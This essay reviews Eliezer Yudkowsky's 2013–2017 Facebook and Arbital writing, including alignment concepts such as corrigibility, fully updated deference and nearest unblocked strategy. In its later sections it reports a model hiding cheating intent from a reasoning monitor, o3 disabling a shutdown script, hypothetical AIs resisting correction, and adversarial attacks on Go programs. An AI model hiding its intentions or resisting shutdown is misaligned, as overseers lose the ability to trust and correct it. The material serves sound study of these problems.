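# Eliezer Yudkowsky's Facebook and Arbital writing, 2013 to 2017

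## From LessWrong to Facebook

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI works on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. MIRI worries most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

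By 2013 most of Yudkowsky's readers knew him from LessWrong, a group blog and forum on rationality and AI. The site's history page traces it to his frustration with people on the mailing list he ran in the early 2000s, who could not reason in ways he thought obvious. He decided that AI safety research would first need people trained to think better. In November 2006 he began writing on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and in February 2009 he used his posts there as the initial content for LessWrong. His essays from 2006 to 2009, on reasoning, science and AI, are known as the Sequences. By 2013 he was also publishing a serial novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, introduced several of MIRI's larger donors to the institute.

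Yudkowsky more or less stopped posting on LessWrong, his own forum, after September 2013. *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*, riceissa's dated list, has 21 posts between January and mid-September of that year. The last of them, on cooperating with agents who have different ideas of fairness, went up on 16 September. The list has only two more posts before October 2017, one from 2 July 2016 and a short decision theory puzzle from that August.

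He kept writing during the gap. The novel reached its final chapter midway through it, on 14 March 2015, and in the same month MIRI issued the Sequences as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. But the ebook was old material and the novel was on a fan fiction site, while he was posting his new short nonfiction on Facebook.

### Why Facebook

Yudkowsky gave his own reason for the move in a LessWrong comment, under a thread about how to attract "intellectual elites" to the site. If he disliked a comment on his Facebook page, he wrote, "I click 'x' on it, and then it's gone without a trace." He argued that able people usually have friends or another mailing list to give them good conversation without the bad comments, so a site that makes them read bad comments loses them. He added that many academics feel too guilty about "censorship" to delete anything themselves, so it helps if somebody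 else does it. He was already wondering about a less democratic voting system that might serve a successor to Wikipedia or to peer review, an ambition close to that of Arbital, the explanation website he designed from 2015. He didn't think Facebook was ideal either, because it offered a pleasant experience in the short term but no continuing gains to the reader's life.

The posting record fits this account fairly well. The list compiled by riceissa includes two notices from December 2012 about what Yudkowsky would delete from LessWrong, and one from February 2013 pointing to an official "uncensored thread" on Reddit. The question of who may remove a comment was under discussion on the site some months before he left.

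The other explanations for the move are guesses, some of them good. The history page on LessWrong attributes it to circumstances: MIRI had enough supporters by then for Yudkowsky to do AI research instead of community-building, and around 2013 many other core members also left for their own blogs or for projects in the San Francisco Bay Area. LessWrong users later suggested two more explanations, neither of which Yudkowsky mentions in his comment. One is that Facebook already had the readers, and most people scrolling through it will not click a link to a blog. The other is that its small text box and cluttered page lead readers to expect low-effort posts and not judge them as essays, which makes posts easier to write.

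In the same discussion, one persistent critic found the choice baffling and argued that Yudkowsky could have reached Facebook's audience without hosting his writing there. He could have kept a blog with pages that people could search, link to and archive, pasted the full text of each entry into Facebook, and let the comments happen wherever he liked. This seems right to me, because none of the advantages anyone has named for Facebook required it to hold the only copy.

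The quality of the discussion is harder to judge. One reader told Yudkowsky that LessWrong's comments were better than those on his Facebook page, even after he had deleted the worst. The critic argued that an author whom nobody may challenge will get worse, as popular novelists do once editors no longer dare to change their work. LessWrong's administrators answered that an author has to write somewhere before the writing can have any value. They had already made a number of changes to the site at Yudkowsky's request, hoping he would return. One user thought this had failed, since he had by then drifted to Twitter, where real discussion was even rarer. That move is evidence against the idea that he mainly wanted better conversation. But his posting record suggests the administrators had some success. The relaunched LessWrong opened to the public on 20 September 2017, his first new post is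 dated 2 October, and riceissa lists 17 posts from then to the end of 2018.

### Robots and unemployment

In July 2013, with American unemployment above 7 percent and newspapers blaming robots, Yudkowsky posted *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*, a dialogue with an imaginary questioner. It was his last long essay before the gap and an example of the kind of writing he was giving up. When a reader asked why he had bothered, he said he wanted to dispel the picture of MIRI as people who look gravely concerned about "AI risk", and to lure young economists into working on the economics of self-improving AI.

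Yudkowsky's argument starts with an example in which a hot dog takes 2 units of labor and a bun takes 1, so thirty units of labor make 10 hot dogs in 10 buns. If a machine cuts the labor needed for a hot dog to 1 unit, some workers should switch to making buns, and the same thirty units make 15 of each. Everybody still works and there is more to eat. Yudkowsky argues that this also happened in practice. Farmers went from 95 percent of the population to 2 percent in self-sufficient rich countries, and the other 93 percent did not end up idle.

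Automation was centuries old and had not suddenly sped up in 2008, but the failure of jobs to return after that year's recession was new. Total spending in the US economy had recovered, and in earlier recessions that had brought the jobs back. There was still useful work for people to do, since plenty of households would hire a cook if they could afford one. Yudkowsky concluded that something had broken in re-employment, the process that moves people from lost jobs to new ones.

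He listed many possible causes without claiming to know which were responsible: licensing rules, benefits that phase out so fast that a poor family may lose 70 percent of each extra dollar it earns, employers who no longer train people, the legal risk of hiring, and central banks that let total spending fall. His best example was Germany, which had about twice as many robots per head as the United States. Its unemployment fell from 11 to 5 percent between 2006 and 2012, after labor market reforms.

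The economist Tyler Cowen replied that the Industrial Revolution was a less comforting precedent than it looked. The machines arrived in the 1770s or 1780s, but British workers saw big wage gains only in the 1840s, after more than fifty years of trouble. Kevin Drum replied in Mother Jones' *The Robot Revolution Will Not Be a Rerun of the Industrial Revolution* (2013) that the new machines would take over cognitive work, and that a machine able to do anything a human can do would create more jobs only for robots. Yudkowsky accepted that this was possible, but said a future event could not explain the unemployment of 2013.

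The toughest objections came from a LessWrong commenter, who opened with sarcasm about how well horses were doing. The commenter argued that steady technical progress can have sudden effects: computers improved for decades before they showed up in productivity figures, and firms may wait for a recession to replace people. The commenter added that some people may be unemployable at any wage, and imagined a sweet-natured boy with an IQ of 70 walking down Main Street and asking for work. Yudkowsky upvoted this and called it the most impressive case for the position he had seen, but he still wanted to know why such people had found jobs in the economy of 1920, and why Germany's economy had recovered. It is about the best exchange on the page, and it began with the sort of comment a Facebook author can easily delete.

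Yudkowsky was probably right about the unemployment of 2013. The US rate fell to about 3.5 percent by late 2019 while automation continued, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent shortage of work.

The argument does not automatically apply to later years. It depended on automation being slow and steady while unemployment rose suddenly, and on most automation having nothing to do with AI. If AI began to take over office work quickly, neither premise would hold.

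Yudkowsky's forecast rested on other grounds. Asked whether AI would *ever* cause mass unemployment, he guessed a "moderately strong 'No'", and he did not expect even a milder version within 15 years, or by 2028. Hanson had modeled a future in which machines first raise wages by complementing workers and later lower them by replacing workers. Yudkowsky doubted that the second stage would have time to happen. He argued that an AI good enough to do most human jobs could also improve itself, and would pass human level before the economy had adapted. After that, either the AI would be friendly and jobs would no longer matter, or it would take humanity apart for raw materials, "after which human unemployment would be zero." So far, the rapid jump past human level looks doubtful. Broad AI has spent several years at middling levels of ability, improving with each release while firms put each version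 to work, and he had expected that stage to be cut short.

### Pigs, chickens and self-models

The second case is a 2014 Facebook post in which Yudkowsky discussed whether pigs are conscious. He has held roughly the same view since, that pigs probably aren't conscious and chickens are even less likely to be. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that neither chickens nor GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, were sentient.

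His reason is that he ties experience to self-modelling, a mind's having a picture of itself as a thing to which events happen. *I Really Don't Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky's Position on Consciousness* (Jemist, 2021) quotes the main passages. In them, Yudkowsky says that in a mind that models itself, even a process as simple as adjusting a neural network's weights will feel like something, because there is somebody for it to happen to. Without the self-model, the same process goes on with nobody there to feel it. On this view, a chicken's reaction to injury is little evidence of experience, since reacting to damage is much simpler than modelling oneself. Yudkowsky would be "fairies-in-the-garden shocked" to find newborn babies sentient, though he would still not want anyone to hurt one, in case the harm reached the later person. He also takes seriously the possibility that he is conscious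 only when he wonders whether he is.

In a reply to Jemist, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, tried to reconstruct why Yudkowsky picked self-modelling, warning that this was his own model of Yudkowsky. In his account, you begin with something observable, that people *say* they have an inexpressible experience of red, and ask what the brain must be doing to produce such talk. You don't start with what consciousness is, because the word may be a label for a confusion. If you can sketch an algorithm that would produce the same talk for the same reasons as humans do, you can ask which of its parts a chicken has. Soares compared this to opening a watch, since a person who sees how the gears drive the hands can be confident about watches without having taken every one apart.

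Yudkowsky has never published the detailed mechanism behind his theory. Jemist, who gave the theory about a 15 percent chance of being right, complained that brains do many strange things, such as predicting their input and binding the senses together, and that Yudkowsky had picked one of them without showing his reasoning. Another commenter objected that people can be absorbed in something other than themselves and still be conscious of it. Rival Voices, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Thinks Chickens (and Babies) Aren't Conscious and I Know Why*, argued that Yudkowsky treats two things as the same that the philosopher Ned Block distinguished, having an experience and having information available for reasoning and report. The philosopher Peter Carruthers long defended a similar view, that animals lack consciousness because they cannot think about their own thoughts, but he has since changed his mind.

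Much of the disagreement is about what kind of thing consciousness is, as an exchange in *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness* (Bensinger, 2021) shows. Eli Tyre held that if chickens are conscious at all, those in factory farms are certainly in a lot of pain, since pain is among the first things one would expect an animal to become conscious of. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, was less sure. He argued that if consciousness is a large, odd mechanism, a simpler version in a chicken might do a quite different job, unconnected to bodily damage. He said he would still probably bet the same way as Tyre, but he saw no basis for high confidence in either direction about chickens or GPT-3.

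That last point seems to be the weak spot in Yudkowsky's position. One LessWrong commenter estimated that, with something like 100 billion animal-years lived in factory farms every year, a person would need odds of around 100,000 to 1 against animal experience before the expected harm shrank to the scale of history's worst atrocities. The figure assumes that an animal's pain matters about as much as a person's, and one can discount that heavily. But other people can't be that certain on the basis of a theory whose details only its author has seen. Soares's advice about method may be sound, but it doesn't settle the question about chickens.

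### What survives of the Facebook posts

People who ask today for Yudkowsky's view on animals usually end up with copies. They are often referred to "A Debate on Animal Consciousness", which the blog The Rational Conspiracy posted in December 2015, or to the excerpts in Jemist's post. Bensinger's post covers a later round of the argument and reproduces whole Twitter and Facebook conversations on LessWrong, where a search engine can find them.

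Whether a post survives therefore depends a good deal on whether somebody copied it at the time. LessWrong users complained during these years that old Facebook discussions were hard or impossible to find. The Sequences ebook contains only essays from 2006 to 2009. From October 2017 Yudkowsky again put finished essays on LessWrong, including pieces on the Go program AlphaGo Zero and on central banks, and these have stable addresses. The comments under the original Facebook posts are more likely to be lost, because people often copied a post without them, and any comments Yudkowsky had deleted were already missing.

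## Arbital and its articles on AI alignment

In the summer of 2014, Yudkowsky pitched a software project to Alexei Andreev, a programmer, who turned it down. Andreev had looked into earlier attempts to organize knowledge online and found "a huge graveyard", as he wrote in *Arbital postmortem*. He changed his mind in January 2015 because he had no better startup idea. He reasoned that at worst he would build a tool useful only to Yudkowsky, and this is roughly what happened.

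Yudkowsky designed the product and Andreev wrote the code. They planned to solve five problems, roughly in this order: explanations, debate, notifications, ratings and karma (a score for each user's standing). They wanted the explanations to improve on Wikipedia. Each page would teach one concept instead of listing facts, and the site would arrange pages in a sequence based on what the reader already knew. Yudkowsky described the design in a 55-page document, and Andreev guessed that they eventually built about 15 percent of it.

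The Arbital team most wanted to explain AI safety. But they thought a site about AI safety, written mostly by one author, would never become a general reference work, so in 2016 they turned to intuitive explanations of mathematics. Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined the team around April. In August the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. At its height the site had about a dozen regular writers and perhaps 50 to 200 readers a day, with most readers redirected from Yudkowsky's old guide to Bayes' theorem.

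Around the same time, the team stopped taking direction from Yudkowsky because they couldn't predict what he would want next and kept having to wait for him. They switched from mathematics to debate and built "claims", statements that users could assign a probability and writers could reuse across posts. LessWrong was in decline, and that December *Arbital as single conversational locus*, by Andreev and his colleague Eric Bruylant (signing as alexei and Eric B, 2016), proposed Arbital as its eventual replacement. Early in 2017 Andreev burned out. Rogstad and Zolayvar then left, and Andreev spent the rest of the year working on a blogging platform for mathematicians before closing the company and handing the software to MIRI.

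### Why it failed

Andreev's main explanation is that almost nobody would write the good articles that nearly everybody wanted to read. In *What's up with Arbital?*, a 2017 status report, he said much the same about debates. He also blamed the features. Yudkowsky, the only serious user, asked for a great many, some of which nobody ended up using, not even him. In Andreev's view, the team spent far too long getting the site to assemble about 30 pages into lessons automatically, when it should have been looking for writers.

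Commenters thought Arbital had partly caused the shortage. Several had believed the site was closed to them, since it ran as a beta test and an author had to approve each comment. One person whom the team had asked for mathematics articles preferred Math Stack Exchange, where people ask questions and thank you for answering. On Arbital, they would have had to pick a topic, imagine a reader and fit the result into a sequence with other people's pages. An early organizer of the Czech Wikipedia said that Wikipedia depends on a dedicated community with its own ranks, rewards and power, and saw almost nothing in Arbital designed to create one. Others asked why nobody had tested the demand by asking people to write an article before there was any software.

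Yudkowsky answered that his design had included incentives for writers from the start, but the team never got round to building them. He had not expected any version they did build to attract many users, and had told them so. (A version of this quarrel appears as a dialogue about startups in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*.)

Yudkowsky is right that nobody tested the full design. But a plan that needs years of programming before any result counts as evidence does not suit a company with $300,000. People who worked on Arbital also doubted that anyone else could reconstruct his vision, even after long conversations with him. The commenters' account seems the best of the three because it explains the shortage of writers, which Andreev mostly reports without explaining, and is consistent with Yudkowsky's view that what Arbital lacked was a reason to write.

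### The import into LessWrong

Yudkowsky, the site's one serious user, had written about a quarter of a million words there, mostly on alignment. The site decayed until pages loaded slowly or not at all and nobody could log in. In February 2025 the LessWrong team, working with MIRI, moved the public pages to LessWrong and announced the move in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. The team also arranged about twenty of the best articles into a reading sequence, though Yudkowsky did not endorse the selection or the order. The topics include the mindset that safety work requires, corrigibility, and instrumental efficiency (planning so well that an observer can't predict the errors).

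The people behind GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, had made an independent mirror years earlier, and it kept the text readable in the meantime. The mirror lacks many of Arbital's features, but it loads quickly.

### Goodhart's Curse

Many of the alignment articles are about what happens when a capable system searches hard for the best way to meet a goal that its makers described slightly wrong. *Goodhart's Curse* covers the most general version of this problem. Yudkowsky named it after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and the optimizer's curse, a result in decision analysis about choosing the option with the highest estimated value.

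Suppose an agent must pick one of 100 options. Their true values come from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the agent sees each value plus an error drawn from the same distribution. None of the estimates is biased. The agent picks the option with the highest estimate, which averages about 3.5. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of the estimates, so the chosen option's true value averages only half of that, about 1.8. With 10,000 options, the top estimate rises to about 5.4 and the true value to about 2.7, so the agent gets a better option but overestimates it by more.

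This agent is disappointed but not worse off, since a random pick would be worth 0. A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* argued more generally that if some choices are better than others, optimizing still beats not optimizing on average. This holds for the 100 options but not for Arbital's example. Five actions there are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are worth −$20 each, and the estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest of the ten estimates belongs to a bad action about nine times in ten. An agent that chooses the action with the highest estimate loses about $17 on average, while one that picks at random loses $5.

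The remedy is to work out how noisy each estimate is and discount the noisy ones. Yudkowsky replied that the agent must then also estimate the noise, and a wide enough search will find the places where its noise estimates are wrong.

He applied the same reasoning to an AI that optimizes a measure U, which its makers hope matches their true values V. Even without ill will, an AI searching for high U tends to find places where U is higher than V, and a more capable AI, which searches more possibilities, will find smaller mistakes in U.

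Yudkowsky conceded that nobody had yet written out convincing conditions for the curse. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, had pointed out to him that with normal distributions, choosing the highest estimate is still the best policy and probably gets a very good result. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* then divided the curse into three mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) developed a later list of four by Garrabrant: luck in the estimates, as above; a proxy that tracks the goal only in ordinary cases; a proxy that merely correlates with the goal, so that raising it achieves nothing; and other agents who game the proxy. Drake Thomas and a co-author, who announced their progress in a comment on the Arbital page, found that much depends on the tails of the distributions. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, strong selection favors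 almost nothing but error, and the winner is worth no more than a random option.

### Weird extremes and failed patches

In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky (2016) argued that the highest-scoring solution to a stated goal tends to lie at an extreme the goal's author did not foresee, even if the AI computes every score correctly. Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the problem, had suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI with that goal would fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces, because making each smile as small as possible produces the most smiles. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the more general point that maximizing some variables tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values.

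Yudkowsky's other example is a machine told to fill a cauldron. If its score rises with the amount of water, it floods the workshop. If its makers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds helpers to carry the rest. If they cap the score at four buckets, it still keeps refilling the cauldron, because that raises the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. If they let it accept any plan that scores above 0.999, flooding the workshop still qualifies, and a step inside the planner that ranks plans by another standard, such as disk space, may happen to select it.

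He saw three main ways to avoid this problem: give the AI a goal that covers everything people care about, build one that optimizes only mildly, or build one that avoids large side effects. He considered all three unsolved.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that when programmers penalize an AI's best plan, the next best is usually very similar. In its example, programmers fix each failure as it comes up in an AI that is supposed to make people happy. The AI first plans to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for that, and it plans to use cocaine. They ban the known drugs, so it sets out to invent a new one. Further bans lead it to pay humans to administer heroin, and then to plan an advertising campaign for the drug. Once they block that too, it goes back to helping landladies take out the garbage, and all seems well until it is capable enough to rewire brains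 directly and to stop anyone from editing it.

The argument applies only when there are too many options to list. In tic-tac-toe, you can ban the center square and be certain that no other square serves the same purpose, but nobody can be certain of having banned every way of drugging people. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gave the real example of Eurisko, an AI program by Douglas Lenat, which several times found a nearby strategy after the rules of a naval wargame were changed. The post is about whether an AI could see enough example patches to infer the ones nobody had written.

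Yudkowsky thought that a set of examples labeled "not what we mean" was unlikely to pin down what people do mean. This has gone better than he expected, and a current language model asked to fill a cauldron recognizes that it should not flood the room. But his argument was about what a search selects, and a system can understand an instruction while its training rewards something else. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating, a clear example of a nearest unblocked strategy.

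Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher who posted essays on Arbital, agreed with most of the article but drew a different lesson, taking it as an argument against building AIs that pursue an explicitly written goal. In the comments he wrote that "maximize X, with a penalty for Y" looked totally doomed, and that reasonable people would mostly explore other designs. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano's alternative, an AI that picks the actions its overseer would approve of, would also turn out to maximize something once somebody worked out the details.

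### Corrigibility and fully updated deference

If the first version of an AI's goal is likely to be wrong, people must be able to change it. Arbital's *Corrigibility* defines a corrigible AI as one that doesn't interfere with attempts to correct it. Such an AI lets people shut it down or rewrite its goals, and it doesn't fool them into thinking a rewrite has worked. Corrigibility is hard to achieve because an AI can't achieve its goal after it is shut down, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown.

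*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a workshop paper that Yudkowsky co-wrote, tried to design a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button. One idea was to compensate the agent so that it expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. None of the versions in the paper had all the desired properties. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* set a more ambitious target, an AI that sees itself as its programmers see it: "I am incomplete and there is an outside force trying to complete me".

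One natural way to get an AI to let humans switch it off is to leave it unsure of its own goal. Suppose it assigns a 60 percent probability to an action being worth +10 and a 40 percent probability to its being worth −20. Acting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the AI first asks a human who knows the answer, it gets +10 in the good case and stops in the bad one for 0, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The AI therefore has a strong reason to leave the human in charge of the switch.

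Yudkowsky called the flaw in this the "problem of fully updated deference". The AI gains from learning what the human knows, but asking is only one way to learn it. The AI could also study people until it had the answer and then act on it, which is worth the same 6. If the human gives the wrong answer one time in ten, asking is worth only 4.6, so studying is better. If the AI finishes studying and concludes that the action is worth +10, acting now yields 10, and asking can't yield more.

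The AI learns about the target its makers wrote down, so if they wrote it down wrong, more learning only makes it more certain of the wrong target. Yudkowsky's Arbital article on Goodhart's Curse gives the example of a target defined by some fact about human brains. A young AI doesn't know much about brains, so it treats people shouting "stop" as evidence about its target. A more advanced one scans a brain and finds that, by the definition it was given, the best outcome is to feed people heroin, and it no longer learns anything about its target from the shouting. If the action is really worth −20 to people, they will refuse it, but the AI still values it at +10, so by its measure obeying them loses 10. An AI that can foresee this stage may also have a reason to avoid being shut down before reaching it.

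*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, describes the argument as MIRI's reply to Russell's group at Berkeley. It reduces the argument to a joke about an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences by covering the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color.

The Berkeley group's case rests on the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell published in 2016. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. They proved that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If the human sometimes errs, the robot should still wait, as long as it is uncertain enough. Their model also implies that a robot certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting, so the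 two sides in effect agree on the mathematics. They disagree about how soon an AI would run out of things to learn, and whether its makers could describe the target well enough by then.

A defender of the Berkeley approach could propose giving the AI so many possible goals that it never finishes learning. Yudkowsky argued that if no evidence can settle the AI's doubts, human behavior can't inform it either, so it again has no reason to listen. An AI cautious enough to cover every possible mistake might also never do anything. One commenter on *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* agreed that uncertainty helps only while there is something left to learn, but did not find the problem very compelling.

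Yudkowsky seems to have shown that uncertainty does not protect against a badly described target. His argument is less informative about when an AI would start resisting correction. An AI with a lot still to learn may stay correctable for a long time, and if people would restart it in an improved form, accepting a shutdown may serve its target better than resisting.

Christiano doubted that corrigibility was so unnatural. In his own post, also called *Corrigibility*, he used the word very broadly, for an AI that helps him find out whether he built the right AI, fix his mistakes and stay in control. He argued that an AI that chooses each action according to its overseer's preferences will be corrigible if the overseer wants it to be. A fairly corrigible AI would then help repair its remaining flaws, so its designers would only have to get close to full corrigibility. This more hopeful view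 depends on the AI's early flaws being ones it would help repair.

### Corrigibility in 2025 and 2026

This work is still a major reason for MIRI's pessimism. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 LessWrong post, quotes a sentence cut from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares. According to that sentence, the intuitions from this research were the real reason for their strong confidence that the problem is hard.

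A commenter challenged one of Arbital's forecasts. Yudkowsky had expected that an AI would by default start looking for ways to prevent a shutdown once it understood that it ran on a computer and that a shutdown would end its actions. The commenter wrote that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 surely understands this, and asked whether anyone would predict that it would hack into Anthropic to avoid being retired.

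It looks wrong as a forecast about every model past that threshold. But in 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The model probably did this to finish its task, which is the reason Yudkowsky had described.

Some researchers accept much of MIRI's diagnosis and try to give AIs a different kind of preference. An agent that ranks every outcome will nearly always prefer either a longer or a shorter run. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, so that they try to do well without having a preference about when they stop. This worked for agents that move around small grids and are far simpler than frontier models.

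*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposed making corrigibility the AI's only goal. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, thinks earlier attempts failed because they treated corrigibility as a limit on some other goal, and that goal gave the AI a reason to resist correction. In an interview recorded in October 2025, he told Robert Wiblin that essentially nobody had yet tested the idea in practice.

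Others think MIRI set too strict a standard for safety. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that safety doesn't require an AI with long-term goals that stay good under extreme optimization, because nobody needs to build that sort of AI, especially at the intermediate levels of ability that matter first.

In January 2026, without waiting for a theory, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. Under it, Claude should generally put safety ahead of other aims, even ethics, when they conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Anthropic's reason, which is close to Yudkowsky's, is that a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Claude may object or refuse to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape.

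Anthropic also wants this commitment not to depend on Claude's doubts about its own judgment. That is a sensible response to the problem of fully updated deference, because a model that became certain it was right would still have to accept correction. But nobody yet knows whether training on the constitution, a prose document, produces that commitment or only a model that can describe it well.

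## AlphaGo and the essay on the missing fire alarm

On 27 January 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion five games to none. Computers had overtaken the best chess players in the 1990s, but Go has far more possible moves than a program can search, and strong players choose among them largely by intuition. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had guessed from Go programs' rate of improvement that one might beat the world champion in about a decade.

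Yudkowsky posted about AlphaGo on Facebook the same day. He wrote that people sometimes asked him what events might mean AGI was close, and that AlphaGo was such a sign, though chess and robotic cars were not. He was alarmed because a neural network had done so well at a game of intuition, although he didn't think AlphaGo's method would scale up to AGI. To him, the result meant human intelligence is probably not that complicated, and that existing algorithms had already captured some of its foundations.

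A commenter in the LessWrong thread *[Link] AlphaGo* answered that this "proves too much". Researchers once thought that searching through combinations was the foundation of intelligence, so the same argument would have turned checkers and chess programs into signs of AGI. Yudkowsky later replied, in effect, that the chess program Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that were little use outside chess, so its victory mostly showed that chess was easier than people had thought. AlphaGo, he argued, applied fairly general methods to Go. He was right, since today's language models also rely on large neural networks and reinforcement learning and owe almost nothing to Deep Blue.

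### Mistakes nobody can see

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Yudkowsky wrote a long Facebook post after the second game and published it during the third. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, republished it as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016).

For much of the first two games, professional players had thought that Lee was doing well and AlphaGo was making mistakes. Yudkowsky suspected that they had misread the board. AlphaGo maximized its chance of winning, even by half a point, rather than the visible territory that humans treat as a lead. He counted this as a case of edge instantiation, like the microscopic smiley faces in his Arbital article.

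He also used the match to explain instrumental efficiency, which requires only that an observer can't predict in which direction an agent errs. AlphaGo did not play perfectly, but if a professional thought the best move was X and AlphaGo played Y, Yudkowsky advised concluding that the professional had overrated X or underrated Y. He compared claiming to spot AlphaGo's mistakes to claiming to see, with the naked eye, where the stock market will go next.

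Early chess programs had habits, such as moving the queen too often, and a human could explain their moves by those habits. The best way for a human to predict a modern program's move is to ask which move will lead to a win. Yudkowsky suggested imagining a time machine that looks ahead and outputs a winning move. The program is weaker than the time machine, but a human can't predict where the two will differ. He thought people should likewise predict a very capable AI whose goal is to make paperclips by asking what would produce the most paperclips, rather than by giving it a personality.

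Then Lee won game 4. Yudkowsky added a note that AlphaGo's loss had "at least partially invalidated" the post. He now thought that its seemingly even games might be a quirk of its search algorithm after all, and that it was probably "superhuman with bugs". The stage at which a machine is partly superhuman but people can still find and exploit its flaws might be wider than he had assumed. MIRI had not thought through that stage in much detail. He still held the whole argument for chess, where programs had passed that stage years before, and expected debugged programs to settle the question about Go in a few years.

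AlphaGo won the match 4–1. Stronger Go programs followed, but they still had bugs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest public Go program. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network but not see its weights. It learned to lure KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, which the attacker then captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The attacker was otherwise a terrible player and lost to amateurs.

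KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked the improved versions and tried two defenses of their own. One was nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns learning from each other, and the other was a different type of neural network. New attackers beat the improved versions and both defenses. The table gives some results, with KataGo's search measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

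| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022, no defense | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, trained on the attack | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024, trained on more attacks | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |

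People can use the trick too. A Go expert on Wang's team learned it from the game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would be hopeless against a human professional.

So Yudkowsky's claim is false for Go as he first stated it. Someone who knows the trick can see that KataGo should defend its ring, and can correctly call it a mistake when KataGo plays elsewhere. But professionals had trained with KataGo since 2019 without, as far as anyone knows, exploiting this flaw, and finding it took a good deal of computing power. Deferring to the machine is still the best policy in an ordinary game, but it fails when an opponent can search for positions the machine has never had to handle. "Superhuman with bugs" also looks less like a brief stage, since a year and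 a half of training against the attack didn't remove the weakness.

### The argument with Hanson

In the March post, Yudkowsky also returned to his 2008 argument with Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, or "foom", in which one AI project has an important insight and rapidly gains a decisive lead. Hanson expected many firms to build specialized parts and trade them, so that nobody would get very far ahead.

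Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo fitted his side of the debate. As far as he knew, DeepMind had not worked with any of the companies that sold Go programs. It kept one well-known search method, built most of the rest from scratch, and overtook all of those companies' programs. An earlier DeepMind program had learned dozens of Atari games from screen pixels, using the same design for each. AlphaGo also improved quickly, going from beating the European champion to beating Lee in five months. Yudkowsky joked that AIs had been about as good as the best humans for "a week in late January".

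In October 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. It was simpler and stronger than its predecessor. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky pointed out that DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and got a better player. As he read Hanson, such accumulated knowledge was supposed to stop any one AI from improving quickly. AlphaGo Zero had also made this progress without the self-improvement on which most of Yudkowsky's own 2008 argument rested.

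Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". He later recalled that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had given AlphaGo about a 20 percent chance against Lee. The public averages on two forecasting sites were around 65 percent just before the match, so the result probably surprised forecasters less than he remembered, though he may have had particular forecasters in mind.

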